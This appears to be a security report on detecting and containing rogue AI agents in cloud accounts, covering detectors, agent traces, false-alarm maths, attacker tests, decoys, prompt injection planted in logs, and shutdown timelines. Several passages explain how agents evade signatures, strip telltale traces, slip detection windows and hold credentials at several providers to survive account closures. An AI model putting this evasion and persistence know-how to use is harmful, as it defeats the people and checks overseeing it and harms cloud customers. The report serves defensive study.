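The alerts at OpenAI and Hugging Face came from monitoring for port sweeps, unusual identity calls and unexpected programs, all of which human intruders also produce. Such detectors can catch an AI agent, but how reliably depends mainly on the agent's goal.

### Seven kinds of detector and four goals

An agent in the cloud may mine cryptocurrency, attack outsiders, steal data, or keep its access for weeks while doing very little. There is least evidence about the last two, data theft and quiet persistence. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* links the transfers to agents under test. In late September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*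 that agents had sent traffic through a legitimate web-security service since at least 6 March. Read and McCarthy report that unauthorised activity on NVIDIA's Brev platform lasted 16 days, though NVIDIA had not published technical details that would show whether an agent was responsible.

The ratings below assume that the customer has turned on the detector and that the agent's operator takes ordinary care. Ratings marked "Inferred" are based on how the detector works, not on a test or a real case.

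| Detector | Mining | Attacking others | Stealing data | Persisting quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of bad addresses | Likely: GuardDuty recognised the pool in the November 2025 campaign | Partial: lists include known control servers, but the agents at Hugging Face used public services | Unlikely: ARTEX-Harvester changed address for almost every request | Unlikely: Cable and colleagues' agents used a legitimate site |
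| Traffic patterns | Partial: Shi and colleagues' classifier worked in a laboratory, but a VPN can obscure the pattern | Likely for sweeps and floods: OpenAI's monitoring flagged a port sweep | Partial: AISI noticed unusual transfers, but flow logs can miss copies within one cloud | Unlikely (inferred): rare, irregular contacts look like ordinary traffic |
| Memory scans and sensors | Likely: Park and colleagues' detector had F1 scores above 92% | Partial (inferred): known attack tools match signatures, but a new script may not | Unlikely (inferred): an agent with a stolen credential can copy files from outside | Partial: Wiz's sensor caught containers with excessive privileges, which an agent may not need |
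| Control-plane rules | Likely if the agent launches machines: GuardDuty has findings for unusual launches | Partial (inferred): the log shows new machines but not their traffic | Partial: Unit 42 lists alerts for exports, but many reads leave no entry | Partial (inferred): the log records new keys, but an agent can keep using an old one |
| Data-access logs | Unlikely (inferred): a miner doesn't need the customer's files | Unlikely (inferred): nor does an attack on outsiders | Partial: the storage log showed the copying in AWS's deletion case, but permitted reads can look normal | Unlikely (inferred): an occasional permitted read looks like work |
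| Bills and quotas | Likely but late: a finance team noticed the charges in AWS's example | Unlikely (inferred): a few hundred requests cost almost nothing | Unlikely (inferred): copying 50 gigabytes adds a few dollars | Unlikely (inferred): an idle agent adds almost nothing |
| Decoys | Unlikely (inferred): a miner can start without touching one | Partial: an apparent agent broke into an AWS decoy, but a targeted attack would go elsewhere | Partial: the same visitor tried to copy data, but an agent may never open the decoy | Unlikely (inferred): an agent that does little has little chance of touching one |

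An agent that mines cryptocurrency has to get past several detectors that are each likely to catch it, while a careful data thief faces no detector that is likely to work. Even weak detectors can catch an agent that has to make many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of raising an alert, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of raising at least one. But an agent may need only one attempt if its stolen credential gives it access to the right folder.

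Repeated attempts also help the agent. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing attack skills, agents altered their attack code to get past defences on the machines. A signature that stops the first version may miss later ones, so a defender who ignores the first alert may not get another.

### Signs that an agent is at work

Investigators also look for traces of the agent itself. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ ломает, ИИ ошибается, ИИ исправляется*, summarises three intrusions in which Wiz found such traces. On one hijacked server, the intruder produced 99 different scripts within a day, one every minute or two while it was active. A comment in one script explained why the previous version had checked access keys incorrectly and how to fix it. In another case, the intruder tried 12 lines of attack and took 602 distinct steps in four and a half hours, or one every 27 seconds.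 In the third, the comments compared the results with those of "another agent". Wiz based some of its conclusions on circumstantial evidence, and the comments in the third case show that agents took part but not that they worked alone.

Elastic adds signs that Hugging Face's investigators noticed, including repeats of steps that had already succeeded and malformed commands straight after skilled ones. Many of these signs come from careless tools or weak models, so an operator could remove them:

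| Sign | Probable cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled user agents, such as "pentest-recon" | The attack software's default settings | Changing a setting |
| Long comments in scripts that run once | The model's coding habits | Deleting the comments |
| Bursts of discovery calls | A script that lists everything at once | Slowing the script down |
| Invented account numbers or web pages | A model filling a gap with something plausible | Checking names before using them |
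| Repeats of steps that already succeeded | Parallel agents without a shared record, or an agent that lost track | Keeping a record of finished steps |
| Malformed commands after skilled ones | An agent that lost track of what it was doing | A better model, or a check before each command |
| Many routes tried, with quick changes after errors | The way agents work | Restricting the agent, which makes it less useful |

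An operator could remove the labels and comments within minutes. Invented names, repeats and malformed commands will probably become rarer as models improve, even if operators do nothing. The last sign is the most durable because operators use agents mainly to try many routes without a person's help.

Labels can also be false, because client software can send any text as its user agent. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes scanners that pretend to be the AI companies' web crawlers. A defender who believed those names would either let credential thieves in or wrongly blame the AI companies.

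Engineers repeat commands and make typing errors too, so Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts rather than blocking on them alone. It prefers to alert on outcomes, such as a data-processing program that opens a command shell, or a program that collects credentials. Those alerts work whether a person or an agent is responsible, and they worked in the noisy campaigns that McCarthy and Ramati describe.

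### A rule that counts discovery calls

One of Elastic's rules shows how hard it is to turn such a sign into a useful alert. The rule divides CloudTrail entries into 10-second windows and raises an alert if one identity makes more than five different kinds of discovery call in a window, for example by listing machines, users, databases, functions, encryption keys and storage folders. Listing the same folder 500 times counts as only one kind of call.

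Elastic says legitimate automation can trigger the rule, including inventory scripts, monitoring systems, security scanners, and compliance tools such as Cloud Custodian. Deployment tools such as Terraform can also trigger it because they check what exists before they change it.

The rule already ignores calls made by AWS's own services and counts only calls labelled as coming from AWS's command-line tool. Terraform and Cloud Custodian normally call AWS through programming libraries, so they would trigger the rule only if someone wrapped them in command-line scripts. The most likely source of false alarms is a home-made script that lists six kinds of resource every night. The command-line filter also makes the rule miss intruders who use a Python library, as the ARTEX-Harvester operator did.

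The windows have fixed boundaries, so a burst that spans two windows can go unnoticed. For example, if an agent makes five kinds of call just before a boundary and five other kinds just after it, it has made ten kinds of call in a second or two, but neither window contains more than five.

An agent that reasons between calls may also be too slow to trigger the rule. The visitor to AWS's decoy averaged one action every eight seconds, or just over one per window. The rule is more likely to catch a script, whether a person or an agent started it.

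Elastic rates these alerts low severity and tells investigators to look for riskier calls, such as creating a key, by the same identity within half an hour. That advice makes sense because compromised identities are rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 cloud identities, of which 10 are compromised, and a detector that flags 95% of the compromised identities and 0.5% of the others. The detector raises 9 or 10 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct, even though it wrongly flags only one legitimate identity in 200.

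The calculation is easier to extend if it uses odds:

$$\frac{10}{99{,}990} \times \frac{0.95}{0.005} \approx 0.019$$

The first fraction is the odds, before any alert, that an identity is compromised. The second is 190, because the detector is 190 times as likely to flag a compromised identity as a legitimate one. The result, 0.019, means one correct alert for about every 53 false ones.

Suppose the company adds a second signal that appears for 80% of compromised identities and 1% of legitimate ones. If the two signals are independent, the odds rise by another factor of 80, to about 1.5 correct alerts for each false one.

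| What raises an alert | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Compromised identities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9.5 | 500 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Both signals, if independent | 7.6 | 5 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Both signals, if half the false alerts share a cause | 7.6 | About 250 | 3% | 2.4 |

Requiring both signals removes 99% of the false alerts but misses about two more compromised identities. The company could put alerts that have only one signal in a slower queue instead of discarding them.

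The last row shows why alerts should be independent of each other. A new inventory script may trigger both the discovery rule and a rule for identities that use a service for the first time. Both alerts come from the same innocent change, so they aren't separate evidence of abuse. A burst of discovery calls followed by a large transfer to an unfamiliar account is better evidence because a harmless script rarely causes both.

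### Tests with AI attackers

Controlled tests could replace such invented rates with measured ones, but few measure detection. In Unit 42's staged attack on Google Cloud, the agents copied the database. Unit 42 lists eight alerts from its parent company's products for the agents' behaviour. Four cover listing resources or permissions, and two cover copying data to an outside project or account. The other two cover unusual access to the service that issues credentials and an attempt to impersonate a service account.

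The list has no alert for the login keys an agent planted, or for the permission an agent gave itself to read the exported data. Unit 42 doesn't state whether the alerts appeared during the attack or in a later analysis. It also gives no times or false-positive rate, and doesn't describe anyone responding. The products could recognise much of the attack, but the test doesn't show that they would have done so early enough to save the data.

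Other tests don't measure detection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models against cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In results from 2026, AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and AISI notes that they also lack penalties for raising alerts, so a model's score doesn't depend on how many alerts it would have set off.

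*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks, first unopposed and then against AI agents that could secure machines, watch for intrusions and respond. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. The number of hijacked machines fell from 16 to zero on a military exercise network and from 11 to six on a company network, where the attacker also progressed a third as fast.

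These effects are large, but the defenders also fixed weaknesses, often within the first 15 minutes. The attacker may have failed because of those fixes rather than because anyone detected it. The study also provides no false-positive rate, since it measured captured targets and hijacked machines.

One result shows that detecting an attacker quickly isn't enough to stop it. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it didn't replace the stolen credentials and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker hijacked 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

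*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether encrypted network traffic reveals what an agent is doing. The team recorded 3,114 runs by AI agents on 20 tasks. Seventeen tasks were ordinary, such as answering questions or writing code. In the other three, the agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable web shop, wrote malicious code or tried to evade a sandbox. The team then trained 13 existing methods on the size, direction and timing of the packets, with the addresses hidden.

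The test set contained 189 harmless runs and 20 abusive ones, so a method that never raised an alert would be 90.4% accurate. All 13 methods scored above 90%, but seven caught fewer than half of the abusive runs. One of those seven caught only three and still scored 90.4%. One of the better methods caught 17 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs.

Detection depended on the type of abuse more than these totals suggest. Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on the web shop but none of the malicious coding or sandbox evasion. Scanning a website produces distinctive traffic, but an agent writing malware exchanges much the same messages with its model as one writing a shopping list app. A provider that monitors only traffic will also struggle to tell them apart.

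The methods would probably do worse in a real cloud. Li and colleagues drew the training and test runs from the same tasks, so the methods had already learned from similar attacks. The methods also raised two false alerts in 189 harmless runs, and at that rate they would raise more than 1,000 in 100,000.

### Decoys

Customers can avoid much of the base-rate problem by planting decoys, such as a storage folder, user or credential that no legitimate program needs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) gives the example of an account that records a million events a day. A detector that flags one event in 10,000 would trigger about 100 investigations a day, while a decoy would trigger one only when someone touches it.

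One research system combines a decoy folder on AWS with an AI investigator. When someone opens the folder, the system groups the related log entries into a session, and the investigator looks up the identity used and its permissions, then writes a report. In a test with ten scripted intrusions that listed, read or deleted files or tried to read them without permission, the investigator fully reconstructed nine. In the tenth, the script waited 20 minutes between listing the folder and reading from it, as an AI agent could also do, and the investigator treated the two steps as unrelated incidents.

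Each report took four to five minutes, though the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. In one place it says the system waits 15 minutes for a session to end, and in another it says three. The table of settings also has placeholders instead of the AI models' names. Manivannan and Alharthi acknowledge that they scored the reports themselves and had no other system for comparison.

Every script was designed to touch the decoy, so the experiment measures how well the system explains an alert, not how often an agent would trigger one. Agents that try everything they find would probably touch a well-placed decoy. But an agent told to copy one particular database has no reason to open anything else. Decoys with obviously fake contents also attracted less interest in the researchers' informal comparison.

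### Watching a customer's own agents

Detecting an overreaching agent means monitoring a program the customer installed on purpose. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that does this for agents running on Google's Agent Runtime platform. A watcher process records the programs, scripts and libraries in the agent's environment, and a language-analysis model checks scripts for malicious code. Google discards the data unless it finds an incident.

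The service looks for cryptocurrency miners communicating with a mining pool, programs searching for credentials or trying to escape the container, and reverse shells, which let an outside computer send commands. A second group of detectors uses logs to find port scans, repeated permission errors and databases copied out of the organisation. All of these detectors are still in preview. The service's monitor can take up to a minute to start, so it may miss what an agent does in its first seconds.

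Nine of the 14 log-based detectors produce low-severity findings by default. They cover port scanning, which was one of the earliest signs of trouble at OpenAI, and exporting data from BigQuery to a storage folder outside the organisation, which is close to what Unit 42's agents did. Copying a Cloud SQL database to an outside folder produces a high-severity finding. If a customer pages staff only for high-severity findings, they would be alerted to the Cloud SQL copy but wouldn't learn of the BigQuery export until someone read the list of findings.

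Some of these detectors have understandably low ratings because they flag things that ordinary agents do. One flags an agent that gets a credential from the metadata server, which is a normal way for a program on Google Cloud to prove its identity. Another flags an agent that starts a code compiler, which a programming agent may do all day. Several detectors also depend on Data Access logs, most of which are off by default.

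The detectors mainly look for behaviour that would be suspicious in almost any program. If an agent has permission to read payroll files and puts them in the wrong colleague's report, it would probably not trigger any detector. To recognise the mistake, someone has to compare the agent's actions with its task, but the cloud's logs usually don't contain the task. As in the ROME case, an investigator would need the agent's own records.

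### AI triage and text planted in logs

Checking 510 alerts at 30 minutes each, as in the example with one signal, would take about 255 hours. Companies increasingly give this work, called triage, to language models, which read each alert and the related logs, then decide whether a person should look at it. Elastic advertises that AI agents cut triage in its own security team from 30 minutes to under three, which would reduce the 255 hours to about 25.

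Speed is only useful if the model recognises real attacks. Elastic replayed the Hugging Face intrusion through a tool that groups alerts into one account of an attack, but it used mock data based on public reports, so the replay can't show what the tool would have caught in the real intrusion. Security Today (2026) reports a harder test by the security company Simbian, which tested 11 models on finding attacks in realistic telemetry. None passed, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each attack tactic. The results were published in April, and newer models would probably do better.

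A language model that reads logs also reads text that attackers wrote. When a visitor's input causes an error on a website, the site often logs that input with the error. Cloud logs also record file names and user agents that users supply. The model may mistake such text for an instruction, a problem known as indirect prompt injection.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as assistants that investigate faults on AWS. The test included 32 realistic logs and error reports with planted commands, and 10 harmless ones for comparison. Each model handled every case five times under each of three sets of instructions. The test system intercepted the commands, so none took effect. The results below show how often five of the models tried to run the planted command word for word:

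| Model | Allowed to make repairs | Told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model not to make repairs was an easy and effective defence for every model except Llama. The cloud providers' filters for malicious prompts did much worse. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, while Amazon's doesn't inspect the results of an agent's tools. The filters detected the same commands without the surrounding log entries, so the log format seems to have made them look routine.

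Models that noticed planted text sometimes still attempted dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never ran a planted command, but in 31 trials it ran a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. Gemini removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then tried to run the rest. Llama attempted dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so letting it make repairs would be risky even without an attacker.

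These models were acting as repair assistants, and Shah didn't test whether planted text could cause a triage model to close an alert. A triage model that can only read logs can still wrongly report that nothing happened, even though it can't damage a server. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that planted text could also put false evidence into an investigator's report. Decoys make this easier because attackers may be able to create files on them and choose the file names.

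The two researchers suggest separating what the provider records, such as the time and the identity, from text that the client supplied. The system would shorten and mark the client's text, and tell the model to treat it as data. Their prototype doesn't do this yet. Instructions alone may not be enough, since in LogJack Llama still ran 30% of the planted commands after being told not to make repairs. It would be safer to have a fixed rule that notifies a person of the most serious alerts, such as a new administrator or a database copied to an outside account, whatever the model concludes.

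## From alert to shutdown

A notice about a new administrator helps only if someone can act on it before the intruder does damage. Several delays add up between a suspicious event and the shutdown, and the response succeeds only if

$$T_{\text{log}} + T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{triage}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

T_log is the time until the log entry arrives, and T_detect is the time a rule then takes to raise an alert. T_triage is the time until a person or program decides the alert is real, including any wait before anyone reads it. T_act is the time until the chosen action takes effect. T_harm runs from the suspicious event to the harm, so it differs for each kind of harm in the same intrusion.

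### Minutes and weekends

The table compares three responses to the same alert on AWS. The log delay is the typical figure AWS gives. The triage times of three minutes with AI agents and 30 minutes without them are Elastic's figures for its own team. The other short delays are assumptions. In the last column, the alert arrives at 6 pm on Friday and nobody reads it until 10 am on Monday.

| Delay | AI triage, automatic action | Staff on duty | Nobody until Monday |
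|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Triage | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 64 hours |
| Action | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 10 minutes | 46 minutes | About 64 hours |
| Log delay as a share of the total | 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

In the Sysdig case, the intruder gained administrator rights in about eight minutes, and AWS refused the first role requests at minute six. That left two to five minutes to prevent the escalation, too little even for the automatic response. The log delay was the biggest obstacle, because without it the automatic response would have taken five minutes and might just have succeeded.

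The later harm was easier to prevent. The intruder created a new administrator at minute 11 and first called a language model at minute 58. The automatic response would have finished at minute 21 and the staff at minute 57, both before that first call.

At Hugging Face, the agents took more than six and a half hours to go from their first command on a server to administrator rights over several groups of servers, so staff on duty would have had almost six hours to spare. But the alert didn't page anyone, and the company cut off access only on Monday. Instant logs would have made no practical difference, because the wait for a person was hundreds of times longer than the log delay. One item on a checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is whether anyone would get a page within an hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

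GuardDuty, which doesn't wait for log files, reports new findings in near real time, according to AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge*. But by default it groups repeats of the same finding over six hours, so someone who dismisses the first alert may not learn for hours that the activity has continued. Customers can shorten that interval to 15 minutes.

Decoys nearly eliminate triage. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes an intruder who tested a decoy AWS key. The company got an alert in real time and contained the intrusion within minutes.

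In *AWS Security Digest #260*, zabuqasem summarises experiments in which AI agents went from a leaked AWS key to copied files in about a minute. A response that waits for CloudTrail can't stop a theft that fast, so the customer has to rely on permissions that block the key's access to the files.

### From one session to a whole account

AWS's incident responders set priorities by asking whether the intruder still has access, whether sensitive data is exposed and whether the attack can spread. The answers also help determine how much to shut down. The actions below are listed from narrowest to broadest.

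| Action | Who can trigger it | How fast it works | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a session | Customer | At once, according to AWS | The key that opened the session, and other identities |
| Disable or delete a key | Customer | About 4 seconds on AWS, but up to 23 minutes for some Google keys | Some temporary sessions, and any new keys or users |
| Isolate a machine | Customer or provider | Usually seconds, though open connections may last longer | Credentials that the intruder has copied from the machine |
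| Block outgoing traffic | Customer or provider | Usually seconds to minutes | Stolen keys used from elsewhere, and channels on permitted sites |
| Cut a quota | Provider, and on some clouds the customer | At the next launch request | Machines that are already running |
| Suspend a project or account | Provider, or the customer for its own project | Usually minutes | Copied data, and the intruder's accounts elsewhere |

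AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a customer can deny one session without changing the permissions of the user or role behind it, or revoke all of a role's sessions at once. Revoking them all also interrupts legitimate programs that use the role. Neither step is enough if the intruder still has the key that opened the session, because they can use it to open another.

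A deleted API key can keep working for several minutes. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted ten Google API keys and kept sending three to five requests a second with each. The keys worked for another eight to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, because the deletion spread gradually through Google's servers. With the slowest key, the ten-minute automatic response would have taken 32 minutes. Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds and its newer Gemini keys in about a minute. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May as a top-priority bug.

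Leon also cites a researcher who found that deleted AWS keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough for a program to create a new credential. A responder therefore has to check what the key did after its deletion as well as before.

Temporary credentials can also keep working after the customer deactivates the key that produced them. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes such sessions and advises responders to attach a deny-all policy to the user. If the intruder has the key of the root user, who controls the whole account, containment is much harder and may not always be possible.

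In the Sysdig case, disabling the original key would have left the intruder with a new administrator account and new keys for four existing users. Brucato and Clark point out that one surviving identity is enough to keep access. They also found a script for a GPU machine that would have made a programming tool reachable from the internet, so the intruder could have reconnected without any AWS credential.

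Responders need a list of everything the intruder created or changed, and the control-plane log provides most of it by default. Cutting off the identities the intruder controls first makes sense, because an intruder who still has one can recreate whatever the responders delete. Isolating a machine is often better than deleting it, because it preserves the evidence and works even if the intruder has turned on termination protection.

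After its 72-hour case, Sygnia recommended allowing access to cloud management only from trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This blocks any stolen key used from outside those addresses, including keys the customer doesn't yet know were stolen. It doesn't stop an intruder working from one of the customer's own machines, and it may lock out an engineer trying to help from home.

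### Quarantine for leaked keys

AWS takes one containment step without waiting for the customer. When it learns that a key has become public, it attaches a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3 to the user who owns the key. The policy, last edited in March 2026, denies nearly 100 kinds of action. A quarantined user can't launch machines, create users or keys, change a function's code, call models through Bedrock, or read or delete stored files.

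To keep the customer's systems running, AWS restricts the key instead of disabling it. A machine that is already on keeps running, but a web shop that uses the key to fetch its product photos would still break.

The policy also leaves many actions unblocked. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant, criticized the policy for letting a quarantined user take on other roles, control running machines and interfere with the audit log. Quinn based this on the policy's text, not on a test. In the Sysdig case, a quarantine on the first key would have blocked the change to the function's code but not the switch to three other roles, whose permissions the quarantine doesn't limit.

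Several people have leaked keys on purpose to find out how quickly strangers use them and how quickly AWS reacts. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes the largest test of the quarantine, which used 75 keys in GitHub repositories. Someone first used a key after six minutes, but the quarantines took four and a half to nine hours. Hercz, in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, ran the same test with one key in 2023, and AWS quarantined it within minutes, according to FAUN.dev's summary. ramimac, in *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, left a key on GitLab, another code-hosting site, for a week, and AWS did not quarantine it during that week.

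Two other tests measured only use. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports results from the security company Cybenari, and Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* compares three code-hosting sites.

| Test | Where the key was | Use by strangers | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codatus | GitHub | First after 6 minutes | After 4.5 to 9 hours |
| Hercz | GitHub | | Within minutes |
| ramimac | GitLab | | None within a week |
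| Cybenari | GitHub | First after 127 seconds | Not measured |
| Cybenari | npm, a library of JavaScript packages | First after 60 seconds | Not measured |
| Truffle Security | GitHub | 43 uses in the first hour | Not measured |
| Truffle Security | GitLab | 2 uses in the first hour | Not measured |
| Truffle Security | Bitbucket | None in 48 hours | Not measured |

Most of these uses were probably not attacks. In the Codatus test, 126 of the 139 uses came from one operation that only checked whether the keys worked. Only five uses went further and listed machines and databases. When the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, almost all the tests of those keys came from one company. But an agent needs only one working key, and the Codatus result suggests it could have several hours to use it before the quarantine. Codatus is a small company that sells a related product, and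 nobody has published a test large enough to explain why its delays were so much longer than Hercz's.

The delay is technically avoidable. Truffle Security built a program that finds and revokes leaked GitHub access tokens, and it revoked a test token 12 seconds after publication. Revoking this quickly is reasonable because a working token on a public page is almost never a false alarm, although anything that relies on the token will stop working.

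Quarantine is supposed to give the customer time to replace the key, but many customers never do. In August 2026, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) found that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys still worked. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users, 929 were already in quarantine. AWS had flagged 112 of those at least three years earlier.

Truffle Security published these figures to launch a product, and "still works" includes keys that can do very little. The median account had spent three cents in July, so most of the accounts were probably abandoned experiments. The 526 company root keys are more worrying, because AWS can attach the quarantine to users, groups and roles but not to a root user.

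### When the suspended customer is innocent

Suspending the whole account would deal with a root key, but it would also stop everything else the customer runs. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in Railway's *Incident Report*, call the suspension a mistake. It was part of an automated action against many accounts, and Google gave no warning. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway has 3 million users.

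| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring noticed failures and paged staff |
| 22:19 | Staff found that Google had suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway filed an urgent ticket and contacted its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restored access, but the machines remained off |
| 22:35 | Applications on other clouds began to fail |
| 23:54 | All disks were ready again |
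| 01:38 | Network traffic began to flow |
| 04:00 | Railway's main services worked again |
| 06:14 | Railway considered the outage over and continued to monitor |

Google reversed the decision seven minutes after the ticket, yet the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, machines and networks each had to recover separately. Then a flood of retried requests led GitHub to limit Railway's connections, which blocked some logins. Railway's applications on AWS and on its own hardware had kept running, but the system that directed visitors to them was on Google Cloud. When that system's stored routes expired, nobody could reach any of Railway's applications.

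The reason for the suspension is less certain. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that it followed suspicious activity, but InfoQ reports that nothing Railway did triggered it. Both could be true if Google's system mistook normal activity for abuse.

A provider can decide when to suspend by comparing the harm it would prevent with the harm it might cause. Let p be the probability that the account is abusive, H the harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and C the cost to the customer if it isn't. Suspension is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

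$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

Suppose a wrongful suspension would cost the owner of a trial account $100 and a hosting company $1 million (both figures are invented). If 20 stolen GPU machines at $20 an hour each would otherwise run for eight hours on the trial account, the harm is $3,200, and the provider should suspend the account even if the probability of abuse is just 3%. On the hosting company's account, even 200 such machines would do only $32,000 of harm, so the provider should suspend it only if the probability is above 97%. In the earlier example with two independent signals, about 60% of the alerts were correct, which is well above the threshold for the trial account but far below the one for the hosting company.

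If the account is flooding a hospital's network, the calculation changes because H then includes harm to people who aren't the provider's customers. The calculation leaves out the provider's own loss when customers stop trusting it.

Staged restrictions reduce the harm from a false alarm. A provider that suspects mining can first block new launches, then isolate the suspicious machines, and suspend the account only if the customer doesn't respond or the abuse continues. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer loses a few machines for an hour instead of having its whole business offline for a night. AWS's quarantine takes the same approach. However, a visible restriction warns the intruder, who may copy data or move elsewhere before the next stage. If the provider suspects data theft, denying reads is therefore a better first step than cutting a quota.

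Even a staged system needs a quick appeal. Railway had an account manager to call, but a student with a free account probably would have waited much longer. The provider also has to decide how much to explain. An honest customer can't answer an accusation without knowing which machine or payment caused it, but an abuser can use the same details to work out what to change next time. If a company's email runs in the suspended account, the notice may never arrive, so the contact address should be hosted outside that account.

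### Agents with accounts at several providers

Railway lost its service on three platforms because all of them depended on one. An AI agent that expects account closures can avoid that weakness by holding separate credentials with several providers.

Agents can collect those credentials during an attack. In a ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, agents gathered passwords and tokens from company code, used them to take over the system that stored the company's secrets, and then stole cloud access keys through a program for building software. In the Sysdig case, one of the compromised AWS users was called AzureADRoleManager. Brucato and Clark think this user connected the account to Microsoft's cloud, but they don't report that the intruder entered it.

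If an agent has accounts with five providers, and each provider independently has an 80% chance of closing its account within a day, the chance that all five accounts are closed within a day is only 33%. The agent can also open new accounts in the meantime. The odds improve if the providers share what they find, because one closure then makes the others more likely.

Closing an account also doesn't stop an agent that runs elsewhere and uses the account only through a stolen key. The agent's program may be on a rented machine in another country, while its model runs on a third company's servers. But if every copy of the agent relies on the same model account, it has a single point of failure, like Railway.

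### Who tells whom

The best-developed exchange between companies concerns leaked credentials. GitHub scans public code for them and reports each one to the company that issued it. GitHub's *Leaked a secret?* says the company sent over 1.7 million such reports in 2022. GitHub says the programme now includes hundreds of issuers, among them AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI. The programme seems to help, since Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket.

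Customers can receive alerts from several sources. After a quarantine, AWS posts a notice in the account's health dashboard, emails the security contact and opens a support case. Customers can also connect these notices to their own paging systems, which is worth doing because an email may go unread over a weekend. GitHub's *Secret scanning public monitoring for enterprises* (2026) announces a preview of a feature that searches for a company's secrets in all public code on GitHub, including employees' personal projects.

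But a notice doesn't guarantee a response. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* reports that a token belonging to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still worked two days after a journalist reported the leak. Of 10,000 secrets Truffle Security tracked on GitHub, 74% still worked after a month. Owners who revoked a secret almost always did so within three days.

Reporting a suspicious agent is harder than reporting a leaked key, which has a recognisable format and one issuer who can disable it. An agent may leave only a list of addresses belonging to different companies, and each company has to work out which customer was responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations only when their staff compared details by hand, a week after the attack. Exchanging such details automatically would be faster, but the companies would have to agree on who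 may receive customer data and how to correct a false report.

### AI agents as incident responders

AI agents can speed up both attacks and the response to them. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents investigate a machine after a break-in. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines, using a mix of attacks based on 372 real compromised machines, and took a snapshot of each disk. Many of the ten attacks ended in cryptocurrency mining. Each agent received a snapshot, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to reconstruct the intrusion and write a repair plan, which three language models then scored against a checklist written by security experts.

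None of the 23 models found and planned repairs for everything on even one machine. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% on average. The models were good at following up alerts, but much worse at searching the disk for things that had raised none:

| Average across the models | Score |
|---|---|
| Detecting the intrusion itself | 75.4% |
| Detecting the ways an intruder had arranged to return | 58.8% |
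| Planning repairs to weak settings | 55.3% |
| Planning the investigation and response | 31.8% |

The second figure reflects a serious weakness in containment. If an agent removes a miner but misses the scheduled task that reinstalls it, the company may close the incident while the intruder still has access. Every model also scored lower on planning than on detection, with a gap of 34.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to propose the obvious first repair and leave out the rest.

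The test used frozen disks, so the agents faced no live intruder and couldn't break anything by acting too soon. It therefore doesn't measure how fast they would contain an attack or how often they would cut off a legitimate user. Newer models would probably score higher, but these results are a good reason to have a person check the repair plan before declaring an incident over.

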